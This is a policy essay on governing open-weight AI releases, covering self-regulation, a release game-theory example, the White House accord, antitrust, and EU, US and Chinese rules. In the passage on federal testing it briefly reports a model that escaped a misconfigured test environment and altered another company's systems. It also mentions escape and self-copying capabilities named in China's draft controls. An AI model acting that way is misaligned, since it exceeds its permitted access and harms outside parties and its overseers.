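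But industry standards can have the same effect if the largest companies write them. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made this objection in September 2026, when Anthropic asked for permission to coordinate with its rivals. He said a small group of "commercially aligned companies" can't be left to write the rules, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

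Developers' knowledge and speed are good reasons to let them help write the rules, but not to let them judge their own compliance. Co-regulation could draw on that knowledge and still let the state punish breaches. The fear of bad law is a better argument for full self-regulation, though its strength depends on how much harm developers would do before the state legislated.

### The argument against

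A developer that publishes a model gains users, publicity and perhaps sales of related services. If somebody uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore take more risk than the public would accept. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made this point about the White House accord when he told NPR that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. He said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk.

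Competition makes restraint more expensive because a company that spends three months on extra tests can lose customers to its rivals in that time. It may then conclude that it has lost business without making anyone safer.

A company can also reinterpret or rewrite its promises, and it has most reason to do so when keeping them would be against its interests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise applies only if the other project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI would judge whether it is.

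Even if a company keeps its rules unchanged, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it follows them. Özcan and colleagues conclude that nobody outside a company can verify that it has put its framework into practice or that the framework works. As a recent example, Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on OpenAI emails the newspaper obtained, that the company had ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach. The public learned of those concerns only after the breach.

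Amodei has proposed a partial remedy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's. The evaluators could check whether a company runs its tests, but they couldn't make it act on the results unless they were given that power.

### Two developers deciding whether to release

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes a description of competition on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each developer thinks it will do better by defecting. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even when developers dislike the result.

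Two developers, A and B, have equally dangerous models and must decide whether to publish the weights. A developer that releases alone gains 10, because it wins most of the users. If both release, they share the users and gain 2 each. If either developer releases, both lose 6, for example through attacks on their own systems or a public backlash against the whole industry. A second release does no further harm, because attackers already have the capability.

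| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: 10 − 6 = 4 |
| **A releases** | A: 10 − 6 = 4, B: −6 | A: 2 − 6 = −4, B: 2 − 6 = −4 |

Developer A can reason as follows:

- If B withholds its model, A gets 4 by releasing and 0 by withholding.
- If B releases its model, A gets −4 by releasing and −6 by withholding.

A does better by releasing whether or not B releases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and end at −4, although both would have had 0 if they had held back. This can happen even when neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

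A sanction can change the outcome. If a regulator fines each developer 5 for releasing, A gets 4 − 5 = −1 by releasing alone and −4 − 5 = −9 by releasing together with B. Withholding gives A 0 if B also withholds and −6 if B releases, so A does better by withholding whatever B does. This requires a fine above 4, the amount a developer gains by being the only one to release. With a fine of 3, A would get 1 by releasing alone but −7 by releasing with B, so each developer would want to release only if the other didn't.

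These figures assume that a developer that releases a model always pays the fine. If it had only a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would have to be above 8. An open-weight release is easy to detect because it is public. It is much harder to check whether the company tested the model properly first, or to collect a fine from a developer in another country.

#### Why open weights make cooperation harder

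Once one developer releases a model with open weights, its capabilities are available to everyone, and the other developer can't undo that by holding back its own model. The loss in the example is therefore 6 whether one developer releases or both do.

The incentives can differ for hosted models. Suppose each developer can launch a hosted model with weak controls, and each launch reduces both developers' payoffs by 3. If B has already launched, A gets 2 − 6 = −4 by following and −3 by holding back. B's launch no longer gives A a reason to follow, because holding back still prevents some of the harm. But A would gain 7 by launching alone, so it is still tempted to go first.

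Self-regulation also becomes less reliable as the number of developers grows. If ten developers could publish a dangerous model, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A promise made by most but not all of them could therefore achieve little. Several leading open-weight developers are in China, and promises by American companies do not bind them.

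#### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that a developer gains more by releasing alone than it loses from the resulting harm. If the gain were 5 instead of 10, releasing alone would give the developer a net loss of 1. Each developer would then prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and a believable promise could prevent release without any fine.

The example also assumes the model is dangerous. If a release caused no harm, both developers would gain by publishing, and a fine would only deprive people of a useful model. Developers who think the marginal risk is small may therefore see no problem to solve.

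The example also leaves out harm to anyone but the developers. Cooperation between developers protects the public only from harm that the developers also want to avoid. If releasing together gained each developer 8 instead of 2, both would end at 2 and be satisfied, no matter how many hospitals criminals attacked using their models.

Finally, the two developers decide only once, whereas real developers face a similar choice with every new model and so can reward a rival for holding back or punish it for releasing. Suppose each holds back until the other releases, and both release every time after that. A developer that releases first gains 4 now and loses 4 in every later round. If it values each round half as much as the one before, the later losses are worth 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which add up to 4 and cancel the gain. Cooperation can therefore last if developers value the next round at least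 half as much as the present one.

A developer that expects to win the whole contest with its next model has less reason to care about later rounds. Trump encouraged this view on the day he signed the accord, when he said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But reputation can restrain a developer as well as a fine would, if customers and investors would punish a reckless release with losses above 4.

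### How voluntary promises have held up

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define what level of risk would be intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

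That last promise could have limited open releases, but the commitments set no penalty for breaking it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025. The most important open-weight developers had mixed records.

| Open-weight developer | Signed the Seoul commitments? | On METR's March 2025 list? |
|---|---|---|
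| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes, after the summit | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) | Yes | No |
| MiniMax | Yes, after the summit | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | No | No |

Mistral had published a framework for filtering requests by July 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found that it didn't include tests of dangerous capabilities. Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI appeared in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, and doesn't specify any result that would require Z.ai to withhold a model.

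Publishing a framework is the easiest promise to check, but it doesn't show that a company follows the framework. Meta published its framework by the deadline, but Özcan and colleagues point out that the framework at the time didn't commit Meta to publishing its assessments. The Seoul text does call for companies to be open about how they carry out their promises, except where this would reveal sensitive commercial information.

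The commitments probably had some effect, since several companies published their first frameworks in the weeks before the deadline. Public pressure and a fixed date seem to have prompted them to publish, but some signatories still produced no framework, and three of the most important Chinese developers had made no commitments.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made one of the industry's strictest promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

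This is close to the reasoning of the developers in the example. If a company stops while a rival continues, it loses its position and the danger remains. The policy concerns the development of closed models, so the change didn't release any weights, but it matters for open weights because it shows how competition can weaken a promise even at a company that has campaigned for caution.

Anthropic's defenders could say that a conditional promise is more honest than an absolute one that the company would break under pressure. The new pledge also commits Anthropic to publishing safety plans and risk reports, which gives outsiders more to examine. But people who had relied on the old pledge had no way to hold the company to it. The change doesn't seem to have severely damaged Anthropic's reputation either, since the company prepared for its stock-market listing later that year.

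Developers don't always behave as they do in the example. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and Tencent reduced the hacking ability of Hy4, although both may also have had commercial or political reasons. These cases show that developers can exercise restraint without a domestic law requiring it, but not that they would continue to do so if they lost most of their customers by delaying a release.

### The White House accord

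Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and access to computer systems in unintended ways.
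- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord, as quoted by IANS, leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

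The external auditor is the most useful part of the accord, because companies now do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify one testing method. A company can hire an auditor it expects to be lenient, and the auditor has a reason to keep a paying client happy. Two companies could also pass very different tests and both claim to comply.

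Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". In the example with two developers, an accord like this would add no fine, so it would change the outcome only if the embarrassment of breaking it lowered a company's payoff by more than 4.

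The government has since made some of the promises easier to check by setting deadlines with the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time than whether the minimum standards are any good.

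The accord does little about open weights. None of its four layers limits when a company may publish a model, and its deployment controls can't affect copies that people run themselves. The external audit could help if the auditor tested what a model could do after tampering and the company waited for the result before publishing. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed either, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo two months after the meeting.

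Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. The accord could become co-regulation if Congress required the audits and gave a regulator power to punish companies that failed them. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked, so this looks a long way off.

#### When developers ask for law

On 9 September, three weeks before the accord, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The example suggests why a developer might sincerely want such rules. Each developer ends at −4 if both are free to release and at 0 if a rule stops both, so even a selfish developer should prefer the rule, provided its rivals are also bound by it.

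Such a rule could also help OpenAI commercially. A large company can pay for tests and lawyers more easily than a small one, and OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models that compete with open ones. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption from competition law were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers. He didn't name a company, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has said he sees no need for an exemption to talk to rivals about safety.

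Both explanations can be true, and the motive doesn't determine whether the rules would be good. OpenAI's call for rules is still evidence against relying on self-regulation alone, because the company has written and followed its own framework for years. However, national rules would leave a gap if they stopped American developers from releasing weights while foreign developers continued.

### Antitrust limits on cooperation

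Competitors that can't trust each other's promises could sign an agreement not to release dangerous models, but antitrust law makes this difficult. The US Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable limits to competition, and an agreement to withhold products limits what customers can buy. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a joint agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation.

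The antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. In 2014, the FTC and the Department of Justice said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this policy as a useful model for sharing information about weaknesses in AI systems, but adds that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI could probably tell Google how an attacker had bypassed a filter, but it would take a much larger legal risk if the two agreed not to publish weights before June.

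A good motive may not protect a safety agreement among AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt that courts may weigh safety against a loss of competition.

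Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by deciding independently, as Mondaq advises. But in the example, deciding independently leads both developers to release. A stronger industry standard, with penalties for publishing too early, would do more to stop them, but it would also look more like an illegal agreement. If Congress set the limit instead, the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other.

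#### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei asked the US government in September 2026 for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

The argument for some legal protection is that uncertainty about the law stops even harmless cooperation between companies. Just Security reports that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies about security because the law is too unclear. Small companies may find this hardest, since they have less money for legal reviews.

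Current and former officials mostly reject an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' request a ruse.

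The Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts with a wide range of political views. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan.

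Guidance of this kind would probably be enough for companies to share test results, warnings and methods. It is less likely to be enough for an agreement to withhold models, which restricts competition more directly. Officials who say safety work is already legal may be thinking only of sharing information. Companies that want to slow down together need permission for an agreement to withhold models.

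### Legal protection in exchange for open releases

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, proposes protecting developers from antitrust liability when they cooperate on safety or against the theft and copying of their models. In return, developers that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

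The institute wants American open-weight models to replace Chinese ones as the usual choice. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The institute argues that developers hesitate to build on American open models because companies release them irregularly. A regular release schedule would let a hospital or a start-up plan ahead.

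The proposal answers part of Ferguson's objection, because if large companies get permission to cooperate, the public gets models that smaller companies can use to compete with them. It also replaces the developer's judgement with an independent evaluation, which would make it stricter than the White House accord if the evaluator had the power to stop a release.

A release schedule creates pressure to pass a model on time, especially if the developer would lose its legal protection by releasing late. The evaluator would need to be free to fail the model, and a delay for safety reasons shouldn't count as a breach. The evaluator would also need a threshold for deciding when open weights are safe enough to release, and developers haven't agreed on one.

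The institute concedes that only a narrow range of models would be suitable. They must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and not so close to a company's best models that they help rivals copy them. The best Chinese open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so an American open model that beat them at everything would have to be nearly as capable as the best closed models, and the case for waiting is strongest for models at that level. A model weaker at hacking but good at ordinary work would fit the proposal better.

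Developers may also decide that the protection isn't worth the publication it requires. If Woodward and Kanter are right, companies can already cooperate on most safety problems without publishing anything. The offer would then appeal mainly to companies that value legal certainty highly or want to cooperate in ways the law might not allow. Congress could make the offer more attractive by also protecting agreements about the pace of development, but that is the kind of coordination antitrust officials trust least.

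## Government rules on releasing and using weights

A government can impose rules on developers that would never agree with each other. How much those rules achieve depends heavily on whether they apply before or after a model's weights are published. Beforehand, one company holds the weights, and the government can order it to test them or keep them private, but once they are published, the government has to apply its rules to everyone who has a copy.

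Governments have adopted or proposed four main kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | The developer | Before release | EU AI Act, for the largest models |
| Licence to release | The developer | Before release | China's draft export licences |
| Ban on use | Government agencies, contractors, sometimes other companies | Usually after release | US order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies |
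| Control on exports or computing power | Chip makers, cloud companies, exporters | Before training, or before a model leaves the country | US limits on chips for China |

A developer required to test a model may still release it after poor results, unless the law also lets someone block the release. Under a licensing system, the developer needs official approval first. Bans on use leave the weights in circulation and stop only law-abiding organisations from using them. Controls on chips can prevent a company from training a dangerous model, but they hold back harmless models too.

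### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, it has required these companies to document their models for regulators, explain them to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from writing documentation for regulators and other businesses. Anyone can examine a published model directly, so the documentation would add less. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because the weights don't show what data they used.

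A model qualifies as open source only if its developer publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence lets anyone use, change and share it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't count as open source if it limits the model to research or makes very large companies ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licence therefore doesn't qualify, because it has a limit of 700 million monthly users. Some Chinese models may not qualify either, since the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

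The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing the weights makes a model easier to inspect but does not make it less dangerous. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

The threshold catches some open models and misses others. At six operations per weight for each token, Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the limit. DeepSeek made R1 from an earlier model, V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

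6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the limit, although R1 was close to the frontier when it came out. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but only if it notices the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

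A recall order would achieve little against an open-weight model, because the developer could only take down its own download page. A fine might still make the developer more careful with its next model if it has money or customers in the EU. The EU AI Act doesn't make developers wait for the Commission's approval, so a company that tests carelessly can publish the weights before anyone checks its work.

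### The United States

The US federal government at first chose to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence didn't justify limits on publishing weights. It advised the government to collect evidence of risk, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act if a model crossed them. This approach works only if officials notice the danger before somebody publishes the weights.

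In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

#### Federal testing

The White House issued an executive order in June 2026 asking developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The administration has since set up a voluntary safety review but has published little about it. Tech Policy Press reported in August that the review apparently excludes open-weight models.

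This exclusion would have an odd effect on Meta's models. During a hacking test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta intends to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, that version would get less government scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta couldn't withdraw it after release.

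Government testers can still examine open models on their own initiative, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but nobody has to give them a model early or wait for their results.

Congress has considered making some safety work compulsory. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill aimed at developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have to:

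- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage
- hire licensed independent auditors every six months
- disclose before each release which risks they assessed and what they found

A company that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. But a smaller company with an equally capable open model would have none of these duties. Revenue is an especially poor measure of danger for open-weight models, because a company can give away a powerful model and earn very little from it.

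The draft would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Trahan and Obernolte also wrote the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is now reworking, perhaps without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only less strict state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the bill's prospects may change in January.

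#### State laws

California's frontier AI law doesn't exempt open-weight models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. A large developer that publishes such a model's weights must therefore report on its risks, as it would for a hosted model, but it doesn't need the state's permission to release it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

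California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations leaves out most open models. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was thought to have reached 10²⁶. A model can therefore have safety duties in the EU without having any in California.

#### Proposals on Chinese models

After the White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable 5, American officials discussed punishing Chinese developers. Lawfare reports a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table". China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the US was using groundless pretexts to stigmatize Chinese companies.

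Other measures restrict who may use Chinese models. In October, the government made public an order that bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. An earlier bill, described in SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*, would have barred federal agencies from using any Chinese AI, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

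The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would encourage adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). The bill advanced on 1 September but isn't law. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* calls the bill's approach a double standard. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and is defending Chinese products, but the bill does sort models by country, which is a crude guide to how dangerous they are.

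The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in a joint report of 20 November. They spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists several of their 12 recommendations:

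- Ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts.
- Remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

The committees fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Their concern about dependence and hidden flaws is reasonable. But while the bans would protect organisations that use Chinese models, they would not protect people targeted by criminals using those models. The bans would also be hard to apply to derivatives. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a contractor using a similar product might not know that it is based on a Chinese model.

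The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because of their price, performance and ease of customisation, and that no American open model competes on those terms. They therefore also want a national programme to develop one, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. An American open model would give honest companies an alternative, but criminals could download it too.

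#### Exports and computing power

Export controls can shut down a closed model overnight, as the June order to Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Once a model's weights are published, its developer can't switch it off, and American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are companies that many users can't avoid, such as chip makers and cloud providers.

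The US limits which chips China can buy. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Lau and colleagues report that a bill before Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them.

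These controls probably slow Chinese developers down, since ChinaTalk describes them as short of computing power. But because the controls target a country, they would slow the development of closed Chinese models as much as open ones, and wouldn't slow American open models. They also can't remove a model that somebody has already trained, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

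### China

China supplies most of the leading open-weight models, so its rules could matter more than American or European ones. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The public could comment until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The list is still a draft, but exporters have had to register transfers of these technologies since the day it appeared.

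The draft treats dangerous models differently from merely powerful ones. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would prohibit exports of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading security systems, escaping test environments or copying itself. It would also prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", meaning data whose leak could seriously threaten political security, the economy or public order.

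Other frontier models would need an export licence if they met any one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten for performance, use, safety or something similar.

ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, above the limit on weights. A developer could stay below the limit by making its next model slightly smaller. The ranking condition is harder to avoid, but it is vague because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

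It is also unclear how the licences would apply to open weights. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Automatic approval of every open release would make the licence little more than a formality, while a power to refuse would let the Commerce Ministry decide which Chinese models the world can download. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models quickly, before the rules are final.

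The ministry says it wants to prevent criminals and other non-state groups from using AI to attack critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk thinks it also wants to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. Both aims lead to the same rule for a frontier model, but the second has little to do with safety. According to Shivam, the restrictions would not cover access through websites and APIs. A company could therefore sell a hosted model abroad more easily than publish its weights, so the draft may encourage more developers to follow Alibaba and keep their best models closed.

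China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, which offers guidance and has no penalties of its own. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it and that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. Chinese officials therefore recognised the danger of open weights before they proposed export controls, even while the government encouraged developers to publish them.

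### The case for restricting release

The case for legal restrictions is that nobody can recall open weights once they are published, and that the people they harm may have had no part in the decision to publish. For example, criminals can use a model against a hospital even if the hospital chooses not to use it.

A simple calculation shows when irreversibility justifies a delay. Suppose a three-month wait would deprive users of 2 units of benefit, publishing a dangerous model would do 50 units of harm, and tests during the wait would reliably reveal the danger. The wait is worthwhile if the model's chance of being dangerous is above 2 / 50 = 4%. If the tests would catch only half of dangerous models, the threshold rises to 8%. Better tests strengthen the case for a compulsory delay, and a delay without tests or repairs achieves nothing.

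Evidence is growing that open-weight models pose a hacking danger. The House committees report that an American frontier developer tested Z.ai's newest open model in September and found that it could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, also called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The committees add that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

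They also cite attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The victims had no say in DeepSeek's decision to publish the model, although the attacker might have been just as successful using DeepSeek's hosted service.

### Objections to restriction

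#### Foreign developers will continue

If the US stops its own companies from publishing weights, people can still download Chinese models. Just Security argues that such a restriction would send universities, start-ups and governments to Chinese developers without slowing China's progress. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* also opposes bans on Chinese models, arguing that they invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It compares such bans to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices.

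As with marginal risk in general, the objection is strong for an American model that is no better than the Chinese models already public, and much weaker for one that is ahead of every other open model. China's draft also weakens the assumption that foreign releases will continue regardless of what other countries do.

#### Power will concentrate

A rule that only large companies can afford to follow would leave AI in fewer hands. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, which supports open weights, argues that the two sides of the debate disagree mainly about when the risks justify restricting a release, and whether restrictions would improve safety or just give more power to the largest AI companies.

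Legislators could limit this effect by restricting only the few most capable models and paying for small developers' tests. Hospitals and researchers would still get strong open models, a few months late. But companies that sell the best closed models would benefit from the delay and have good reason to lobby for a longer one. A restriction should therefore lapse unless the government can show that the danger remains.

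#### Defenders will lose access

Security teams sometimes need models whose rules they control, as Hugging Face did in July. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. It also recommends dropping export controls and focusing on the companies that provide access to models, which it argues are often best placed to act. That approach would catch misuse through a cloud service but not on an attacker's own machine.

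A law could instead require developers to give vetted defenders access to any restricted model. A small company that had not applied for access before an attack could still use an older open model, which may be good enough for investigating a break-in.

### Whether weights are speech

An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they publish.

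Two older cases point in different directions. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to post encryption software online. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

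Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because a training process produces them rather than a programmer, and nobody can read them the way programmers read code. But researchers do publish weights to share what they have learned, and other researchers study them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects weights, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

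In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court described the protections that such a system needs. The censor had to decide quickly and prove that the film was not protected speech, and a court had to review the decision promptly. A similar system for approving the release of weights would need clear criteria and a short deadline, so that an agency could not block a release by never answering. Requiring tests carries less legal risk than requiring approval, because the developer can still publish. A rule about which models federal agencies may use carries even less risk, since it restricts the government's own purchases.

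### Equal tests and tiered release

Tech Policy Press calls for the same safety reviews for open and closed models, and Amodei also supports compulsory tests for both. Critics reply that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards within minutes. Tech Policy Press answers that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, for instance by training another model on its answers. That is true, but it understates the difference, because a closed model's host can detect and stop some of these attempts.

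A better approach is to test what a model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Governments could give open and closed models the same test but attach different consequences to the result.

This leads to tiered release, in which the permitted level of access depends on how dangerous a model is. Özcan and colleagues want to get away from a simple choice between open and closed, and Just Security recommends judging open models one by one because blanket export controls would stifle American innovation without stopping misuse at home. A law along these lines might look like this:

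| What the stripped model can do | If the developer hosts it | If the developer wants to publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Little that existing open models can't | Launch it | Publish |
| Help attackers substantially in ways defenders can fix | Launch it with filters and customer checks | Give defenders access first, then publish after an agreed period |
| Help somebody kill very many people | Restrict it to vetted users, if anyone | Don't publish |

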